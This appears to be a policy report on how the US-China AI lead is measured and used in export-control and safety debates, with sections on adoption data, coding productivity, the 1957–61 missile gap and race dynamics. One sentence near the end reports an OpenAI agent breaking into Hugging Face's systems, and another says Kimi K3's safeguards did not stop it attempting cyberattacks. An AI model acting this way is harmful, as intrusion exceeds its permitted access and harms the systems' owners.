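Download figures for open-weight models come mainly from Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish such models. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads of new models in the year to August 2025, overtaking American developers. By January 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had been downloaded more than 700 million times.

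Hugging Face counts a download whenever a computer requests a particular file, usually the small one that describes the model's settings. A company that tests its software on a fresh machine 100 times a day can generate 3,000 downloads a month without having a single user. Another company may download a model once, copy it to its own servers and serve a million people. The count also leaves out closed models such as GPT-6.2 and Claude. It therefore measures influence among people who build on open models, where China leads, and misses most of what American companies sell.

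### Firms and the "AI Plus" targets

More than 30% of China's larger manufacturers used AI in June 2026, according to People's Daily. Official statistics generally count an industrial company as "larger" if its annual revenue is at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million). In the United States, the Census Bureau surveys firms of all sizes and industries about their AI use every two weeks. The share that used AI rose from about 10% to about 17% around the end of 2025, largely because the bureau began asking about AI in any business function instead of AI in producing goods or services.

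Surveys of big companies give much higher numbers. The consultancy McKinsey found that 78% of organisations were using AI in 2024, a figure cited by Misra and colleagues, and 88% in 2025. But nearly two-thirds of the companies in the 2025 survey had not begun to spread AI across the business. A firm that had tried AI in one department counted the same as one that had reorganised around it.

The State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for AI adoption in its August 2025 "AI Plus" plan, which aims to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The plan calls for use of "intelligent terminals", AI agents and similar applications to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but it doesn't define precisely what counts as use. In January 2026 the industry ministry and other agencies added 2027 targets for manufacturing, including 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality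 datasets and 500 model use cases.

Officials can meet goals like these without much change in how people work. If a third of people replace their phones every year, and every new phone has an AI feature and counts as an intelligent terminal, the share of people with one would pass 70% in just over two years, even if nobody used the feature. Local governments and state companies also have reason to report a trial as adoption, just as mobile operators once counted "5G package" customers who had no 5G phones. Wang reports that China has already built more than 120,000 "high-quality" datasets, so a goal of 100 for industry looks easy unless the ministry applies a much stricter definition.

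The targets may still help. If a subsidy persuades a factory to try an inspection system that works, the factory will probably keep it after the subsidy ends. From the adoption rate alone, we can't tell that factory from one that installed the system to please an official.

### From written code to released software

Software is the best place to test whether use leads to results, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

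The table gives their estimates for developers who used all three kinds of tool: one that completes lines of code, one that works alongside the programmer, and one that works alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to accept changes into a shared project.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
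| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

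A simplified version of their model has one stage, with AI output *A*, human effort *H* and equal weights:

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If *A* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. Raising *A* to 2.8 while *H* stays at 1 raises *Y* to 1.24. Even unlimited AI output would raise *Y* only to 1.26, so producing more than that would require speeding up the human part or handing it over to AI.

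The gains shrank again when software reached its users. Demirer and colleagues found many more new apps in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, a smaller rise on Google Play and little change on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study also doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be. Adopters also chose when to start using AI, and matching can't fully rule out that they were about to become busier anyway.

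Microsoft's evidence of rapid adoption comes from the early stages of this process. It reports that code uploads to GitHub rose 78% in a year, to 380 million in the first quarter of 2026, and that pull requests linked to AI agents grew 28-fold in ten months. If releases lag as far behind as Demirer and colleagues found, a country could be well ahead on either number without producing much more working software.

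### Productivity in other work

Measured productivity gains from AI are large for some tasks and small for whole economies. In a 2025 study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15%. The St. Louis Fed's survey found that generative AI saved 1.6% of all American working hours, or about 38 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. A study of 25,000 Danish workers found time savings of about 3% among users, but no effect larger than 1% on earnings or hours by the end of 2024.

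Company surveys show the same gap between use and output. In early 2026, economists including Nicholas Bloom published a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The models have improved a great deal since most of this evidence was collected, so the effects may now be larger. Comparable studies of China are much rarer, so there is no good basis for ranking the United States and China by what AI adds to their output.

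### Tasks, hours and renewals

A better measure would start with completed tasks, so that tokens used in failed attempts would not raise the count. A statistical office could take a fixed list of common tasks, such as processing an insurance claim or correcting a software fault, and count how many were completed with AI's help and did not need redoing within a month.

Hours saved need to be measured directly, because people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI abilities, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested that newer tools do speed programmers up, though the comparison was harder because many no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Timing randomly chosen tasks with and without AI would be expensive, but a few thousand workers in each country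 would be enough for a useful estimate.

Renewed spending is the easiest of the three to collect. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced in July 2026 that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, had passed 30 million paid seats, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft Q4 revenue rises 18 pct* (2026). That is a better sign of value than 30 million free accounts, but an employer can pay for a seat that nobody uses. The share of seats that customers renew at full price a year later would be more informative, because a failed trial rarely gets a second year's budget.

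Analysts could allow for lower Chinese prices by counting renewed contracts instead of adding up their value, or by counting the firms that still use a system a year after its subsidy ended.

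## How lead metrics enter AI policy

No government publishes the hours AI saves or the renewal rates for AI products, so officials make policy with the numbers they have. Since 2021, American officials have used estimates of China's progress to justify research budgets, export controls, looser rules for developers and government reviews of new models.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and that China could overtake it as the world's AI leader within a decade if trends did not change.

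The commission turned this warning into targets. It asked Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and to aim to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. It also wanted the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling China their best lithography machines. Congress never came close to the research target, but it funded chip factories through the CHIPS Act, and the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted exports of lithography machines in 2023.

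Several members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence held senior jobs at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which sell computing services to the government. In 2021 the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. Halfway to 2031, American companies still make the strongest models.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

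On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave up the idea of a fixed lead in a speech at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work (Boston Global Forum, 2022). Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. On 7 October the Commerce Department began to require licences, which it would normally refuse, for selling China the most powerful AI chips and the tools to make advanced chips.

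An analyst can measure whether a country leads by two generations, but not whether its lead is "as large as possible," so a government with that aim can treat any gap as too small. More than three years later, the Institute for Security and Technology's memo *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) still asked what end state the controls were meant to reach and how to measure their success.

The department also had to define a powerful chip, which it did using processing speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia slowed the links but left the processing speed that matters for AI almost unchanged. It legally sold this chip in China as the H800 until the department tightened the rule in October 2023.

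### DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia H800 chips. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Nvidia then lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, and President Trump called the release a wake-up call.

Many commentators concluded from DeepSeek's models that export controls had failed and that developers no longer needed huge numbers of chips. Gregory Allen, then at the think tank CSIS, told a House committee that the first claim had some merit and that the second was wrong. The first claim is weaker than it looked, because the original export rule allowed the chips DeepSeek reported using.

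American companies used DeepSeek to support different requests. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", and asked for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted work. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia wanted looser ones. Nvidia said that blocking its H20, a weaker chip made for China, had not stopped China's AI progress and had only hurt American leadership, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress*.

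The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, contained more than 90 measures. It told agencies to remove rules that slowed AI, to consider a state's AI laws when awarding money, and to encourage open-weight models. It also called for location checks on exported chips and directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate Chinese models. In the same month, the government let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China after stopping the sales in April. Officials argued that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology.

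The US loosened its chip export controls again in January 2026. The Commerce Department had presumed it would refuse licences for chips such as the Nvidia H200, but it began reviewing applications case by case, with conditions, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Brookings' *Ball game's over* reports that the US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing objected, and by mid-May Nvidia had sold no H200s in China.

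### Washington after Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Two days later, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that a gap of six to eight months had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks" (reported in Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Fedasiuk's estimate fits K3's lag on the Artificial Analysis index but not its longer lag on Epoch AI's index.

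K3 revived proposals that officials had killed a year earlier. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists them:

- adding Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would cut them off from American suppliers without a licence;
- a security advisory to discourage American companies from using Chinese models;
- an order making any American company that hosted a Chinese model liable for security breaches;
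- supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) adds that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted America to embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, but officials took care to defend ordinary distillation and open-weight models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

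The results of the joint British and American test of K3 appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's release, and put it well below the best American models in cyber security. By then the argument was mostly about open models in general. The administration dropped the bans it was considering after an outcry from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List in response to the distillation allegations.

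Separately, government review of new models affected American companies. In June the administration forced Anthropic to cut off access to one of its most advanced models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warns that foreign customers could conclude that they shouldn't depend on American AI. A voluntary framework followed that lets developers submit closed models for review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework does not cover open models such as K3. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought this could help Chinese open-source companies.

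The main new restriction after K3 was on rented chips. On 16 November, as Trump left for talks with Xi Jinping, the Commerce Department announced a crackdown on overseas data centres and chip smuggling, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). The rule restricts remote access to advanced American chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). It also covers sales to third-party data centres in arms-embargoed countries and requires licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

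K3 probably added urgency, but the idea was older. The House had voted 369 to 22 in January to control remote access, and the Senate had not acted. The department had also issued guidance in May that exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever it operates, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

### One gap, opposite policies

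The same few estimates support almost every position in this dispute.

| Gap as described | Who used it | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| About seven months | Chris McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations | Controls work, and closing loopholes would give a lead of years |
| About seven months | Jessica Brandt, same organisation | Sanction companies that distil American models |
| Ahead, but not the main question | Michael Horowitz, same organisation | The race to adopt AI matters more |
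| Close to the frontier | Commentators on K3 | Controls may not be working |
| K3 near the top | David Sacks, outside adviser to the White House | Keep rules light |
| K3 near the top | *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* | Test every model for safety before it reaches the market |

The first three come from one article, CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The doubts about controls appear in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. TechCentral.ie's *US v China* reports Sacks's view that the "Kimi Panic" had to stop because light regulation was working. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls for testing every model. Just Security also published *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose title gives a third answer.

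A gap can serve both sides of the argument over export controls because it doesn't measure what the controls did. The effect of the controls is

effect = gap with controls − gap without controls,

and nobody can observe the last term. If Chinese models would be two months behind without controls, then a seven-month gap means the controls added five. If they would be seven months behind anyway, the controls added nothing.

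Evidence about shortages is more useful. McGuire notes that DeepSeek admitted it couldn't serve V4 Pro to most customers because it lacked chips. The Business Times reports that Z.ai had planned to release its three-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but that better defences against distillation delayed it and the rule on overseas chips could push it into 2027. These are effects of specific restrictions, though the evidence covers only a few companies and, in Z.ai's case, relies on anonymous sources.

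The November rule allows a fair test of the forecast that scarce compute will lengthen China's lag in 2027, because people on both sides made their predictions before the rule took effect.

Safety rules divide people in the same way. Sacks reads a small gap as a reason not to burden American companies. It can also be read as a reason to test more urgently, since anyone can download a cheap Chinese model near the frontier. In the joint test, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. But *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) argues that banning such models in the United States would not remove them from the rest of the world. It adds that Hugging Face used a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, to defend itself when an OpenAI agent broke into its systems.

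### Who supplies the figures

Most of the people who supply these numbers would gain from the policy that they recommend.

| Supplier | Claim | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The US is at least several months ahead and could lock in 12 to 24 | Rivals with less compute |
| OpenAI | The lead is narrow | Fewer legal limits on training and products |
| Nvidia | Controls did not stop China | Sales in China |
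| Semiconductor Industry Association | The American share of chip capacity fell to 12% | Subsidies for its members |
| Think tanks | From "weeks" to seven months | Influence, press attention and donations |
| CAISI | Six to eight months | A larger budget and role |

Anthropic's figures come from its policy paper *2028* (2026), which asks Congress to tighten chip controls and clarify that "distillation attacks" are illegal. Both measures would also hurt companies that sell cheaper models. Sacks accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition", and OpenAI and Anthropic were both expected to go public within months. Nvidia has an equally clear commercial interest, since it sells the chips that the controls restrict.

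Think tanks are harder to classify. AEI employs Fedasiuk, who put the gap at weeks, but AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* quotes Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, who put it at about seven months. According to AEI's *Our AI Race with China*, Mahmood also urged Congress to authorise and fund CAISI, whose measurements are used in much of this debate. In 2025, the Foundation for American Innovation's *U.S. Companies Are Helping China Win the AI Race* had put China "at most six to nine months" behind, so by Mahmood's figure the gap had barely changed in a year.

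A claim deserves more weight when it goes against the interests of whoever makes it, though having an interest doesn't make a number wrong. DeepSeek had reason to call V4 a match for the best American models, but conceded in its paper that the model lagged them by three to six months. Alarming results would help CAISI's budget, but its K3 test was reassuring. However, that result also suited its parent department, which runs the export controls.

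*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) describes an American lead that fell from three years or more in 2022 to months and then, "seemingly", to weeks after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. The article discloses that Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published it, so the newspaper has an interest in how the lead is reported.

### How Beijing uses the same figures

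Chinese state media mostly quote Western sources. In October 2026 China Daily cited Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of a 3% gap, Artificial Analysis rankings, Stanford's AI Index and token counts from OpenRouter. It also quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who said China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek. Zhang was the only Chinese source, which makes China Daily's case more persuasive abroad.

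Chinese officials and state media use the small gap to argue that American restrictions are hostile and useless. *Kimi K3 under fire, part 2* (Li, 2026) reports that they treated the accusations against Moonshot as part of a campaign to contain China. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who attribute the reported ban to American fear of losing a monopoly.

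Chinese executives have often been more pessimistic than the government. Anthropic cites one at a large cloud company who called the effect of receiving restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Executives want to buy chips and the state wants self-reliance, so each side stresses the evidence that suits it. Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests it is willing to accept a larger gap for a time to build a domestic chip industry.

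The Chinese government may not see itself in the race that American officials describe. In April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through the economy rather than build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, do name AGI as their goal. Chan also estimated that China's best models were several months or more behind the best American ones.

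### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator told Congress that selling China advanced chips was like selling rockets to the Soviets during the space race. The U.S.-Soviet rocket race also produced the best-documented false alarm about a technological lead.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. A month later a panel advising President Eisenhower warned that by 1959 Soviet intercontinental missiles might be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground. In August 1958 the American intelligence agencies jointly concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capability to field 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. Newspapers and politicians treated this estimate of Soviet production capacity as a forecast of actual production.

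High estimates of Soviet missile numbers were useful to many people. Senator John F. Kennedy attacked the Eisenhower administration over the "missile gap" in 1958 and again in his 1960 presidential campaign. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates. Eisenhower doubted them, partly because photographs from secret U-2 spy flights showed no large deployment. But the planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and he could not publish the photographs without admitting to the flights.

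In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from its Corona spy satellites, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. Later accounts put the actual number near four. The United States had several dozen intercontinental missiles by the end of that year, as well as missiles on submarines, so the missile gap was in America's favour.

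Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, still expanded the programme, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In a 1967 speech he said that with better information "we simply would not have needed to build as large a nuclear arsenal". He also defended the decision, on the grounds that in 1961 he knew the Soviet Union could build a large force but not whether it would.

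### Acting on a false alarm

McNamara's defence is the main argument for acting on warnings. If ignoring a true warning would do far more harm than answering a false one, a sensible government will answer many that turn out to be wrong. The response can also be useful in itself. After Sputnik, Congress created NASA and funded science education, and both outlasted the missile gap. Some warnings only look false. The specialists who warned in 2016 about losing the lead in supercomputers seemed wrong for years because China had stopped submitting its fastest machines to the public list.

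Racing to stay ahead costs money, but the rival's reaction is a stronger argument against it. Soviet leaders answered the American missile build-up with their own, and by the early 1970s they had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* notes that chip controls similarly give Chinese policymakers a reason to build a fully self-reliant supply chain. False alarms about falling behind also make people less willing to listen to the next warning.

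A simple formula sets out the trade-off. Responding pays if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C* + *d* × *H*,

where *p* is the chance that the warning is true, *L* is the loss if the rival takes the lead, *e* is the share of that loss that the response prevents, and *C* is the cost of the response. The last term covers safety. If the government or its companies cut safety work to move faster, *d* is the resulting rise in the chance of a serious accident and *H* is what the accident would cost.

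Suppose that *L* is $1,000 billion, *e* is 30%, *C* is $50 billion and *p* is 25%. The expected benefit is $75 billion, so responding is worth a net $25 billion. Now suppose that the response also cuts testing before release, which raises the chance of a $2,000 billion accident by two percentage points. This adds $40 billion to the expected cost, so responding now loses a net $15 billion.

The government could also commission an independent test first and respond only if it confirms the warning. If the test is right 80% of the time, there is a 20% chance that the warning is true and the test confirms it (0.25 × 0.8), and a 15% chance that the warning is false and the test still confirms it (0.75 × 0.2). The government would then pay for a response only 35% of the time.

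| Response | Expected benefit ($ billion) | Expected cost ($ billion) | Net ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once, keep safety work | 75 | 50 | +25 |
| Act at once, cut safety work | 75 | 90 | −15 |
| Test first, keep safety work | 60 | 17.5 | +42.5 |
| Test first, cut safety work | 60 | 31.5 | +28.5 |

The figures are invented, but two results hold fairly widely. Testing first is the better choice here unless the delay costs more than $17.5 billion, and for K3 the delay was one week. Cutting safety work is a separate decision that needs its own justification. In this example, it would be worthwhile only if it let the response prevent 46% of the loss instead of 30%, and skipping a few weeks of tests is unlikely to do that.

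Some advocates of racing reply that *L* is far larger because the country that leads in AI may gain a lasting military advantage. If so, even a small *p* justifies a response with serious downsides. But anyone who expects AI to be that powerful should also expect AI accidents to be very harmful, so *H* grows along with *L*.

The formula also assumes that the rival doesn't react. If the response makes the rival speed up, *p* rises, and the government may help cause the outcome it feared.

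### Race rhetoric and safety work

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race exists, because it encourages developers to skip precautions and makes cooperation between countries harder. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) argues that there was little evidence of a Chinese sprint towards superhuman AI, while American companies and officials were using that supposed sprint to justify their own.

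Leaders have put speed ahead of safety in several documented cases. Three weeks after R1 came out, Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". In April 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to let it relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Competition wasn't the only reason for these changes. Vance also opposed European regulation on principle, and OpenAI's rule applies to American rivals as much as to Chinese ones.

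Anthropic argues that if Chinese companies are level with American ones or close behind, developers will rush their releases and governments will hesitate to regulate. It says a lead of 12 to 24 months would leave time to set rules and give Washington more influence over Beijing on safety. Anthropic also dislikes the word "race" because it implies a finish line. It points out that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025.

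A mathematical model supports part of each argument. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford University, models teams that compete to build a powerful AI first and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. When the teams know each other's abilities, the leader takes more care if its lead is large, as Anthropic would expect. But more teams, or more hostility between them, can increase the danger, and policies that widen the American lead by cutting off Chinese companies are likely to increase hostility. A large lead also helps only if the leader uses it to slow down, and in Anthropic's favourable scenario American companies are still releasing much stronger models in 2028.

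In the model, the danger grows as the teams learn more about each other's abilities, because a team that knows the contest is close has the most to gain by cutting corners. In the missile gap debate, better information weakened the case for a build-up, because photographs showed that the United States was well ahead. A precise, public measurement showing that American and Chinese AI are nearly level could have the opposite effect.
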